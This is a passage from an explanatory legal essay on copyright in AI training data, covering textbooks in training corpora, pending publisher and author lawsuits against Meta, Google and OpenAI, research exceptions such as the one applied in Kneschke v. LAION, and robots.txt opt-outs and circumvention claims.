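The *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against Meta by Elsevier, Cengage, McGraw Hill and others, quotes internal messages about the value of books. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of" for training were books, and another called LibGen the most valuable dataset the company had so far. The publishers chose these quotations, and the messages concern books in general. But LibGen is rich in textbooks because it grew out of collections of scientific and technical books.

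Textbooks reach a corpus by several routes:

- **Pirate libraries.** Besides LibGen, developers have used Anna's Archive. Thirteen publishers, including Pearson and Wiley, sued that site's operators, who had reportedly offered model developers high-speed access in exchange for cryptocurrency, according to Publishers Weekly (2026).
- **Crawlers.** A lecturer may post a chapter on a course page, where a crawler finds it. The publishers allege that C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, also contains text from a Z-Library site and from Scribd, a subscription library. C4 made up 15% of the training material for the first Llama model.
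- **Scans.** A developer can buy printed books and scan them, as Anthropic did.
- **Licensed files.** Academic publishers such as Wiley and Taylor & Francis have sold access to their catalogues.

There is little public evidence about particular textbooks, because most developers don't publish their corpora. But MathPile's compilers counted the textbooks they downloaded, and court records establish that Meta copied LibGen. The best evidence that a particular textbook reached a commercial model is often the model's output. The publishers report that when they gave Llama two short sentences from James Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, it continued the section almost word for word. It reproduced Stewart's examples of functions, including the cost of mailing an envelope and the ground's acceleration during the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

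That output is good evidence that Llama memorised the passage, but it does not identify the source. The same examples appear in earlier editions, and students and lecturers have copied them onto many websites.

### The "textbooks" behind the Phi models

In 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Textbooks Are All You Need*, a paper about a small programming model called phi-1. They trained it on about six billion tokens of code and programming discussions from the web, filtered for educational value, and less than one billion tokens of Python "textbooks" generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They then trained it further on machine-written exercises. Despite the paper's title, they did not train it on published textbooks. The model solved about half the problems in a standard set of short programming tasks, which was unusually good for its size.

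The result suggests that clear, ordered explanations are efficient training material. It does not show that developers need real textbooks, or that machine-written ones avoid the copyright question. GPT-3.5 learned to explain Python from a training corpus that OpenAI has not published.

### A goat, a turnip and a shed

Suppose a physics textbook contains a problem about a goat on a flat shed roof 5.0 metres high. The goat kicks a turnip horizontally off the edge at 6.0 metres per second. How far from the wall does the turnip land?

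The solution has students imagine that the goat merely nudged the turnip over the edge, because the turnip's sideways speed does not affect how long it takes to fall. The fall takes √(2 × 5.0 ÷ 9.8), or about 1.01 seconds. In that time the turnip travels 6.0 × 1.01, or about 6.1 metres, sideways. The solution includes a drawing of the turnip's path and a warning not to use the 6.0 when calculating the fall.

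| Part of the page | Does copyright protect it? |
|---|---|
| The equation, the strength of gravity and the answer | No, these are facts |
| Treating the sideways and downward motions separately | No, this is a method |
| The idea of an object leaving a roof | No |
| The wording of the problem | Probably, but thinly, since there are few ways to pose it |
| The wording of the explanation and the warning | Yes, though another author may use the same teaching trick |
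| The drawing | Yes |
| The selection and order of the chapter's problems | Yes, if the author made creative choices and did not just follow the standard syllabus |

A chatbot that has learned the method can write a new problem about a suitcase sliding off a balcony without infringing copyright. If it repeats the problem with the goat and the turnip and changes only the numbers, the author has a reasonable claim. A plainer problem, such as "a ball leaves a 5.0 m ledge at 6.0 m/s", would have so little protected expression that almost nothing short of an exact copy would infringe it.

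Solutions to a textbook's problems can also infringe its copyright. In *Addison-Wesley v. Brown* (1963), a federal court in New York stopped the sale of unauthorised solutions to the problems in Francis Sears and Mark Zemansky's physics textbooks. The decision is old and comes from a trial court, but the case is unusually close to what students now ask chatbots to do.

### The four factors

Training a general model on a physics book so it can answer all kinds of questions looks about as transformative as training it on a novel. The developer's position is weaker if it sells the model to schools as a physics tutor, because the tutor and the book have the same purpose, as the two research tools did in *Ross*. An educational purpose may not make the use fair. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected fair use for a commercial copy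 shop that sold students bound excerpts from academic books.

The kind of work, one of the fair-use factors, favours the developer more for a textbook than for a novel, because much of what the model learns from a textbook is unprotected. According to a 1975 Senate report on the copyright bill, however, material written mainly for the school market was less open to classroom copying than material written for the general public, because schools are its customers.

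**Amount.** The developer normally copies all the text, though extraction may discard the drawings. Relying on *Sega*, it can argue that extracting the physics from a page requires copying the page. An owner can reply, relying on *Ross*, that the developer did not need this particular book. The physics of falling objects is also in books from the 1920s that are out of copyright, and in free textbooks whose licences allow commercial use. The reply is less convincing for an advanced immunology text, because older books may lack the material.

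Textbook owners' best arguments concern the market for their books. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement*, describes one based on how people buy textbooks. Someone who wants a favourite author's new novel won't readily accept a substitute. But textbooks are chosen by an instructor or school system, and in higher education students usually pay for them, so those students have a strong reason to accept a free chatbot that is good enough to get them through the course.

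Publishers also sell study guides, solutions manuals and homework software. In the complaint against Meta, they describe asking Llama for a study guide to Stephen Lucas's *The Art of Public Speaking*. They allege that the guide followed Lucas's choice and order of topics and copied some of his expression. If so, the harm is easier to fit into copyright law than general market dilution, because a book's copyright owner also controls adaptations of it. But a guide that only explains how to structure a speech would not infringe, even if McGraw Hill, the book's publisher, lost a sale to it.

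Students have already replaced some paid study aids with chatbots. Chegg, a company that sells answers to textbook questions, lost nearly half its market value in a day in May 2023 after its chief executive said ChatGPT was affecting sign-ups. Chatbots' effect on textbook sales is harder to judge, because used copies, rentals and free textbooks had been reducing those sales for years. Some publishers also have protection that Chegg lacked, because students have to buy access to a publisher's platform if their instructor sets graded homework on it, however good the chatbot is.

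A developer's best reply is that students turn to a chatbot for the physics, which nobody owns. If a model trained only on free textbooks could explain the turnip problem equally well, copying the commercial textbook did not cause the lost sale. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria asked the plaintiffs for this kind of comparison. Copyright owners would have to show that their textbooks made the model noticeably better at tutoring. Developers value books highly, which gives the owners some support.

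Textbook copyright owners therefore have a better chance than most of proving market harm, although copyright protects less of the content in their books. Their case would be strongest against a company that copied their books and sells an AI tutor for the same courses.

### The four suits

None of these suits had produced a ruling on fair use by early December 2026.

| Suit | Filed | Court | Who is suing |
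|---|---|---|---|
| *Elsevier v. Meta* | 5 May 2026 | Manhattan, later moved to northern California | Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow |
| *Sullivan v. Meta* | 2 July 2026 | Northern California | Six textbook authors and one author's company |
| *Hachette v. Google* | 10 July 2026 | Manhattan | Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and Turow |
| Textbook authors against OpenAI and Microsoft | 14 August 2026 | New York | A group led by Michael Sullivan, who also leads the authors' suit against Meta |

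All four are proposed class actions, and the plaintiffs in each allege that the companies copied their works for training and removed copyright information.

In *Elsevier v. Meta*, the publishers allege that Meta copied their books by torrenting, by downloading web scrapes and again during training. They also allege that Meta distributed books while torrenting, citing Meta logs that they say show about 40 terabytes of uploads between April and July 2024. They are also suing Mark Zuckerberg personally, alleging that he authorised the piracy after Meta had considered licences. They say Meta stripped copyright information from pirated books but left it on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and they treat this difference as evidence of concealment. Meta has said in other litigation that it removed such text because it was repetitive.

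A Meta spokesperson responded that courts "have rightly found" that training on copyrighted material can qualify as fair use, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. That is accurate, but the ruling in *Kadrey* depended on evidence that the plaintiffs failed to provide. The publishers wrote their complaint to fill that gap, with examples of outputs for textbooks, novels and travel guides. Judge Chhabria, who ruled in *Kadrey*, will probably assess them. On 22 October, he ruled that the publishers' suit was related to *Kadrey*, which normally means he takes it over, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026). He has set the first trial against Meta for 3 May 2027.

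In their *Class Action Complaint*, Sullivan, Saladin and colleagues (2026) bring similar claims against Meta and Zuckerberg, but only on behalf of textbook authors. They argue that proving harm to textbooks requires separate evidence about course adoptions and the economics of new editions. In their related New York suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, they argue that if models can absorb each new edition as it comes out, schools may stop adopting textbooks and authors will have little reason to revise them. OpenAI argues in the other New York cases that training is fair use. Judge Stein is handling those cases, so the New York textbook suit may well reach him too.

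Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on works it had obtained for strictly limited purposes through Google Books and other services, and on web scrapes that included pirated text. The 2015 *Google Books* decision covered search and snippets, so Google would have to justify training separately. It would, however, have a better answer to accusations of piracy for any file that a publisher had sent it.

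Hachette and Cengage first tried to join an existing class action against Google in California. In January 2026, Google told the judge that the publishers could file their own case but should not "hijack" the existing one, according to Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. They filed their own case in New York that July. Google had not commented when The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training* appeared.

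### Author or publisher?

Textbook authors tend to give up more of their rights than novelists do. Sullivan and his fellow plaintiffs assigned exclusive publication and distribution rights to their publishers in return for royalties. They can still sue because American law also lets a "beneficial owner" bring a claim, and someone who transferred a copyright in exchange for royalties normally qualifies. A writer hired to produce chapters for a flat fee usually doesn't, because the publisher is then the legal author.

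The same book can appear in two suits. McGraw Hill lists *Essentials of Investments* among its sample works in *Elsevier v. Meta*, and two of the book's authors, Zvi Bodie and Alan Marcus, are suing Meta with Sullivan. The publishers' proposed class includes beneficial owners, so it would already cover both men.

The textbook authors have asked Chhabria to appoint their lawyers to represent a separate subclass. The publishers replied that authors and publishers "rise or fall together" in proving infringement and that any conflict over dividing the money is speculative until there is money to divide. PayAuthors' *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) also reports the publishers' estimate that the authors' suit was at least fifteen months from class certification, when courts usually appoint class lawyers. The authors in *Kadrey* also opposed the request, according to PayAuthors'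 *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). Chhabria was due to hear the request on 29 October.

The publishers are right that both groups need to prove the same copying, but they could soon disagree over how to divide a settlement. Suppose Meta paid $3,109 for a textbook, the average per work in the Anthropic settlement before fees. An even split would give the author about $1,555. If the publisher instead applied a 15% royalty rate, the author would get about $466 and might have to share it with two co-authors. The split suggested in the Anthropic settlement was even for trade books, but for educational works it depended on the contracts.

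Licences for future training could further divide publishers and authors. A publisher might accept a smaller payment for past copying in exchange for a profitable licensing deal, while an author might prefer that no model train on the next edition.

### Open textbooks

OpenStax, a non-profit publisher at Rice University, gives its textbooks away online. Most, including *University Physics*, are under CC BY, so a company may copy them for training even if a fair-use defence fails. A few, including the calculus series, are under CC BY-NC-SA.

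OpenStax's online books carry a notice that nobody may use them to train large language models, or feed them into generative AI products, without OpenStax's permission. The notice appears even on books under CC BY, where it conflicts with the licence. OpenStax cannot revoke CC BY for people who follow the licence's terms, so under copyright law the notice is probably closer to a request than a binding restriction, but OpenStax could try to enforce it as a term of using its website.

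LibreTexts, which began at the University of California, Davis, hosts a much larger and more mixed collection. Instructors assemble textbooks there from pages by different authors, and each page can have its own licence, often CC BY-NC-SA. Many of the books include a licensing page that lists the number of pages under each licence and the number with none declared. A developer who wants to train only on text it has permission to use therefore has to filter LibreTexts page by page.

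A NonCommercial licence on an open textbook, as on other works, stops commercial training only if courts reject fair use. It more reliably stops other publishers from selling the book. John McMurry's *Organic Chemistry* was a commercial textbook from Cengage until he moved it to OpenStax in 2023 under CC BY-NC-SA. Students can now read it for free, and other publishers may not print and sell it without permission.

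## Does a research purpose excuse the copying?

A university that trains a model on an openly licensed textbook can usually rely on the licence. Many research corpora also contain text that nobody licensed, and their compilers often justify copying it by pointing to research. They may mean that they are researchers, that they use the text for research, or that they release the dataset for research only. These claims have different legal effects.

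### Researchers, research and "research only"

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes a dataset of links to images on the web, each with a short description. When a photographer sued it, LAION told the court that it was a non-profit association of researchers (LG Hamburg, 2024). This claim about who did the copying matters a great deal in Europe, where the most generous exception is open only to certain organisations.

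In the United States, who copied a work mainly affects how much its owner can recover. Courts cannot award statutory damages against a non-profit educational institution, library or archive that copied a work in the reasonable belief that this was fair use. Owners also can't normally recover damages from a state university, because states are immune from such suits. A company's research laboratory has neither protection.

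MathPile claims fair use because the project promotes research and education. A court would consider that stated purpose under the first fair-use factor, but it would also look at what MathPile's compilers did with the text.

Microsoft's terms for MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions and passages from web pages, describe the data as "intended for non-commercial research purposes only". Microsoft also offers it "without extending any license or other intellectual property rights". A company that builds a product with the data may break these terms. But a doctoral student who follows them still has no permission from the people who wrote the passages, so she needs a copyright exception just as the company does.

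In the notice for its largest dataset, LAION recommended research use and discouraged "ready-to-go industrial products", but this was only advice. LAION licensed its own contribution under CC BY, which allows commercial use, and added that "The images are under their copyright."

A research-only label can still help a dataset's compiler show that it intended the data for research. The label would be less convincing if the compiler knew that most downloads came from companies building products.

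### Eight articles in a chemist's files

Section 107 mentions scholarship and research, but in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) the Supreme Court explained that none of the uses listed in the section is presumptively fair. Interest groups had asked for such presumptions, and the drafters had refused. Courts therefore weigh the same four factors for a researcher as for anyone else.

The best-known research case, *Texaco*, concerned the oil company's photocopying of journal articles. The company employed between 400 and 500 scientists, so to avoid examining everyone's photocopying, the two sides picked one at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. The publishers then chose eight articles from his files, all from the *Journal of Catalysis*.

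Chickering copied the articles in full, or asked colleagues to copy them, and kept them in case he needed them. He never used five of the eight. According to the Second Circuit's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994), the research centre had one subscription to the journal at first and three from 1988.

The court rejected fair use by two votes to one. *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, explains that the employees copied whole articles for convenience, which was not transformative and reduced the publishers' income from subscriptions and licences. The court described a system that would "multiply available copies while avoiding payment". Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that making a copy to keep and consult was an ordinary part of research.

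Texaco could have bought permission from the Copyright Clearance Center, which licensed photocopying on behalf of publishers. According to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the centre set a company's fee using its number of employees, the journals' prices and a short survey of its copying. The company could then make unlimited copies for internal use.

The ruling concerned what the court called "institutional, systematic copying". The court expressly left open the case of a professor or independent scientist who copies articles for their own research, and said that an individual's personal copying might well not infringe. A student with 300 papers on her laptop is close to that case. A university laboratory that downloads three million papers for a shared corpus is harder to place, because it is not a business but its copying is institutional and systematic.

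*Texaco* rules out the argument that copying is fair because it helps scientists do their work. It doesn't decide whether training is fair use, because Chickering copied the articles to read them.

### How much does non-commercial status help?

A university starts with an advantage over a company under the first fair-use factor, but that advantage can be small. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the court that had decided *Texaco* accepted that the Internet Archive's free lending of scanned books was not commercial. It still rejected fair use, because readers could use the scans in place of the publishers' e-books.

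Non-commercial status counts for more when the use is transformative. Judge Chhabria left open the possibility that non-profit training is fair use, despite his concern about market dilution. In its 2025 study, the Copyright Office considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the outputs could not reproduce parts of the copied works.

Giving the results away doesn't make a company's copying non-commercial. Under *Harper & Row*, the test is whether the user stands to profit from the work without paying the customary price. A free model that attracts customers to a company's paid services could meet this test, as could an internal experiment run to decide what to put in its next product.

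### Article 3 of the European directive

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives researchers a firmer right. Article 3 requires every member state to let research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for text and data mining if they do it for scientific research and have lawful access to the works.

Universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research can qualify. They must either be non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. They may work with companies and use their technology, but an organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

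Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access publications and pages that anyone can read online. Stieper's *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI* considers researchers who want to train a specialised language model on German libraries' e-books and databases. The libraries hold much of this material under contracts with publishers, so a university may already have lawful access to it.

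Using a pirate library almost certainly does not count as lawful access. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his opinion on Article 4, the general mining exception, which companies can use too. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he wrote that lawful access excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. His opinion does not bind the court. Article 3 also requires lawful access, though, and it would be strange to read that requirement as allowing a university to mine LibGen.

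Owners can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3. The directive also makes contract terms unenforceable if they prevent mining that Article 3 allows. A publisher that sells a university access to its journals therefore cannot forbid the university's scientists to mine them, though it may limit downloads to keep its servers secure.

According to the directive's preamble, legislators created the exception because legal uncertainty was holding back European researchers, and because they expected an exception limited to research organisations to do copyright owners very little harm. Since they expected so little harm, they also told member states not to make researchers compensate owners. That expectation is harder to defend if companies can use what the researchers build.

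### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION, sells his pictures through a stock agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION took a list of image addresses and descriptions from Common Crawl's archive and downloaded the images. Its software checked whether each description matched its image, and LAION published the addresses and descriptions of the matching pairs. The published dataset had 5.85 billion entries and contained no images.

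One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Kneschke. On its website, the agency told visitors not to use automated programs to download or scrape the site's content. Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to forbid LAION from copying the photograph again for training datasets.

LAION accepted that it had made a copy, but first argued that the copy was only temporary because its software deleted each image after the check. The court rejected this because LAION had not shown how long it kept the images and had downloaded them deliberately for a separate analysis. The judges doubted that the general mining exception applied, because the agency's opt-out was probably valid. They decided the case in September 2024 on section 60d of the German copyright statute, which puts Article 3 into national law.

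The table shows how LG Hamburg dealt with Kneschke's objections to treating LAION as a research organisation.

| Kneschke's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Compiling a dataset is not research | Research includes preparatory steps, such as collecting data, that aim at later findings |
| Companies train commercial models on the dataset | LAION gave the dataset away, so its own purpose was not commercial |
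| Some of LAION's members work for AI companies | Two members' jobs do not show that a company controls LAION |
| An AI company financed the dataset | The way an organisation is funded does not decide whether its research is commercial |
| A co-founder was willing to give a company early access after it contributed $5,000 | Even if that was preferential access, nothing showed that the company had decisive influence |

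LAION denied receiving money from the company that Kneschke said had financed the dataset, but acknowledged that the company had provided computing resources in its early days.

Kneschke had to prove both influence and preferential access, which is difficult for an outsider. The exception also applies when a company pays for an entire dataset, as long as the company does not control the non-profit and downloads the finished dataset on the same day as everyone else.

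The Hamburg appeal court upheld the ruling on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes building the dataset as applied research because the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial use by others did not matter unless a company had decisive influence. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a reprint of a court notice, adds that the appeal judges considered commercial access inherent in LAION's open-source approach. They also held that LAION could rely on the general exception because the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable.

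It is less clear whether the research exception also covers training. The appeal court also treated the later use of the dataset for AI training as applied research, according to a case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. But Kneschke had sued only over the download, so the law firm Grünecker, in *AI and Copyright* (2025), reads the ruling as covering creating datasets but not training generative models on them.

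A month earlier, the Munich court had made the same distinction under the general exception in GEMA's case (LG München I, 2025). The German research exception, section 60d, uses the same definition of mining. If other courts follow Munich, a university could assemble a corpus under section 60d but need a different justification for training on it.

Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that data mining requires large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one description doesn't qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that only the dataset was at issue, according to the AFP report *Datensatz für KI-Training* in Unternehmen-Heute.

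Before ruling, the Federal Court may ask the EU's highest court to interpret the directive. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected it to ask, including about the research exception. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

A win for LAION would be less useful to people who publish text corpora, because LAION released links to photographs, whereas a corpus like MathPile contains the papers themselves. Article 3 allows researchers to copy works and store them securely, for example to verify results, but not to publish the copies. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research, but the researchers must end access when that work is finished. An unrestricted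 download on Hugging Face fits neither case.

### The British exception

Since 2014, section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if their sole purpose is non-commercial research. They must credit the source unless that is impossible in practice. As under Article 3, a contract cannot take this right away.

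The British test depends on the research rather than the organisation doing it, so a company employee could in principle qualify and a university could fail. For example, a university would probably be covered if it analysed a million news articles to study how reporters describe floods, but probably not if an insurer paid it to do the same analysis for a product that sets premiums.

The British rule is also unusually strict about how the copy is used afterwards. A researcher infringes copyright by using it for any other purpose or by passing it to someone else without the owner's permission. Someone who builds a corpus under section 29A therefore can't post it online, even with a research-only label.

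### Data laundering

In September 2022, the writer and technologist Andy Baio published an essay on what he called "AI data laundering". He objected that universities and non-profits gather material under the more favourable treatment that research receives, and that companies then build products with it, benefiting from the copying while others are accountable for it.

His main example was Stable Diffusion. Two non-profits, Common Crawl and LAION, gathered the data. Researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway developed the model and trained it on parts of LAION's dataset, with computing power from Stability AI. Stability AI then sold access to the model through an app.

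Books3 reached language models by a similar route. An independent developer compiled it, and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included it in the Pile. Meta trained the first Llama model on it and offered that model to researchers for non-commercial use, but businesses can use the later Llama 3.1.

These histories show that research data reaches commercial models, but not that a research exception protected the companies. Anyone would have struggled to claim lawful access to the pirated books in Books3. When authors sued Meta, the company defended its own copying as fair use and did not rely on EleutherAI's status. A company that trains on images from LAION's list has to download them itself and needs its own justification.

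The objection is stronger as a claim that copyright becomes harder to enforce. Kneschke sued a small association over one download, and an order against the association would not have affected models that companies had already trained. A copyright owner who wants a defendant with money has to show what a later company copied, and that company may not have kept records.

Defenders of open datasets reply that without such datasets, only large companies could study how training data affects a model. LAION told the Hamburg court that publishing its method let other scientists follow and build on it, and that other works had cited its paper on the dataset 1,403 times by April 2024. Openness also let researchers at Stanford discover in December 2023 that LAION's dataset had links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version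 the following year.

Copyright owners have benefited too. Because Books3 was public, the journalist Alex Reisner could publish a search tool in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that let authors check whether it contained their books. Cooper and colleagues needed the same collection to measure which books Llama had memorised. Outsiders can't do either with a corpus that a company keeps secret.

This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect training data, but inspection doesn't always require a public download. HathiTrust's research centre lets scholars analyse copyrighted books on its own secure systems without taking the text away. That would be enough for someone who wants to count duplicates or look for a particular author. It is much less practical for a university that wants to pretrain a model, because pretraining may need thousands of processors and repeated access to the whole corpus.

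### Where the research defence stops

A copyright exception covers a particular person's use of a text, so it does not carry over to the next user. The table shows how this applies when a text passes from a university to a company.

| Step | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university copies text to analyse it | Article 3 applies if access is lawful | Section 29A applies if the research is non-commercial | The university must show fair use |
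| The university publishes the text | Article 3 does not cover this | Infringes without the owner's permission | A separate use that the university must justify |
| A company copies the text to train a product | The company needs Article 4, so opt-outs count | The research exception does not apply | The company must show that its own use is fair |
| A company sells a service built on the university's model | Depends on whether the weights or outputs contain protected text | Depends on whether the weights or outputs contain protected text | Depends on whether the weights or outputs contain protected text |

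For datasets, the research defence therefore usually ends when the university publishes the text, and at the latest when the company makes its own copy. Labelling the dataset research-only does not extend the defence.

If the university trained the model lawfully and the weights hold no protected text, a company that downloads the weights copies nothing that belongs to the books' authors. It can sell a chatbot built on the model without relying on any copyright exception, although it could not lawfully have copied the books itself. The university may have promised the authors nothing, and the company has no dealings with them.

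Lawmakers could close this gap by limiting what research organisations may release, but that would also restrict the independent science that the exceptions exist to support. Payment is another possibility. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether open training datasets qualify under section 60d and proposes compensation and new rules on the research exception.

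## Can owners refuse, and what does the law say outside the United States?

A website's operator can ask AI companies not to train on its pages, or try to keep their crawlers out. Asking makes little difference under American copyright law. If training is fair use, the company needs no consent, and if it isn't, the company infringes even if the owner never objected. In the European Union, a refusal in the right form can make otherwise lawful training unlawful. Japan and Singapore allow most commercial training even if the owner objects, while the United Kingdom generally requires a licence for it.

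### Robots.txt, terms, paywalls and a shared signal

Operators have used robots.txt files since 1994. Each set of rules names the crawler it applies to. These two lines turn OpenAI's training crawler away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Robots.txt works only on crawlers programmed to fetch the file and follow its rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal standard for robots.txt in 2022, warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

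Website terms can forbid training, but they are written in ordinary sentences, which a simple crawler does not read. Some paywalls withhold an article until the reader logs in, while others send the full text to the browser and hide it behind a pop-up, which a crawler can ignore. Operators can also have their servers refuse requests from known crawlers, but a crawler can get around this by disguising itself.

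Only whoever runs a site can use these tools, and that person may not own the text. A novelist who posts a story on a fan-fiction site can't edit the site's robots.txt file or control copies that people paste elsewhere. A new rule also comes too late for pages that a crawler has already saved, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008.

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF for a single robots.txt entry about AI training, so that site operators would not have to list each company's crawler. An operator could refuse training on the whole site but allow it for one folder, such as press releases. An existing rule against all crawlers does not count as the new entry, so operators have to add it (Sasson 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

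*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun supporting the signal and Google plans to do so in 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promised support "in the coming months" and described the effort as voluntary. Meta has made no commitment.

The companies also differ on what the signal covers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will stop Gemini from using a site's pages both for training and to answer questions. Microsoft lets site operators decide on each use separately, but warns that refusing to let it use pages in answers could make a site less visible in its AI products.

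Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that the draft treats silence as permission. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of the company Raptive called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection is more serious for owners, because a company whose own crawler honours the signal could still get the same page from an archive. Others think such standards already go too far. Tori Noble warned in Techdirt in June 2026 that measures against AI crawlers also threaten journalists, researchers and archives, who depend on crawling too.

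### How many sites refuse, and how many crawlers comply

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of about 14,000 web domains to track changes in their robots.txt files and terms. These domains supply three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules closed off at least 5% of the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Website terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so a crawler that checked only robots.txt would have missed most of these restrictions.

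In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites refused any. If developers obey these refusals, the new web text they collect could become scarcer and less reliable.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers comply with robots.txt. They changed the rules on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. One institution's logs may not be typical, and bots that hide their identity are much harder to count.

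A more recent figure is weak evidence of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. ScalePost, a company that tracks these crawlers, counted about a billion requests from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 30 days across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt, but that is still about 1.5 million, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property, and a crawler needs to fetch the file only about once a day to follow it. Crawlers that always obey the file could produce this figure, and so could crawlers that fetch it and ignore it.

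### Circumvention and contract claims

American owners have tried two main legal theories to enforce a refusal, circumvention and breach of contract, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is your site's robots.txt giving content to AI models for free?* Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act. Courts disagree about whether fair use is a defence, so an owner who expects to lose on fair use might still win on circumvention.

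The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI's crawler had bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), on Barry Sookman's blog, quotes the judge's explanation that a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request".

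Ziff Davis tried again with new allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of robots.txt, but the judge refused to let it add them (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein, 2025). Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) explains that he had also dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim because it protected essentially the same rights as copyright.

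A login page supports a circumvention claim better. The statute covers measures that require a visitor to apply "information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access, and a password is information. A pop-up over text that the browser has already received is closer to the sign on the lawn. Courts are still deciding the cases in between. Techdirt reported that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's circumvention suit against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile. Reddit has brought a similar suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, although Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts.

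A contract claim can fail even when a site's terms clearly forbid copying, because federal copyright law may override the claim. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius had arranged curly and straight apostrophes in some songs to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. The federal appeals court in New York still rejected the contract claim, because the promise Genius wanted to enforce was essentially a promise not to copy.

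On 6 October 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in an Ontario court for using their journalism to develop Claude (Karadeglija, 2026, *Anthropic sued by major Canadian news publishers for copyright claims*). They allege that the company breached their websites' terms and circumvented technical measures against copying (Karadeglija, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*). Karadeglija writes for The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs. American rulings don't bind the Ontario court, and instead of fair use, Canada has fair dealing, which covers only listed purposes. One of these is research, which Canadian courts have read broadly enough to include research for profit.

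### Article 4 and the right to opt out

Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive is broader than the research exception in Article 3. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

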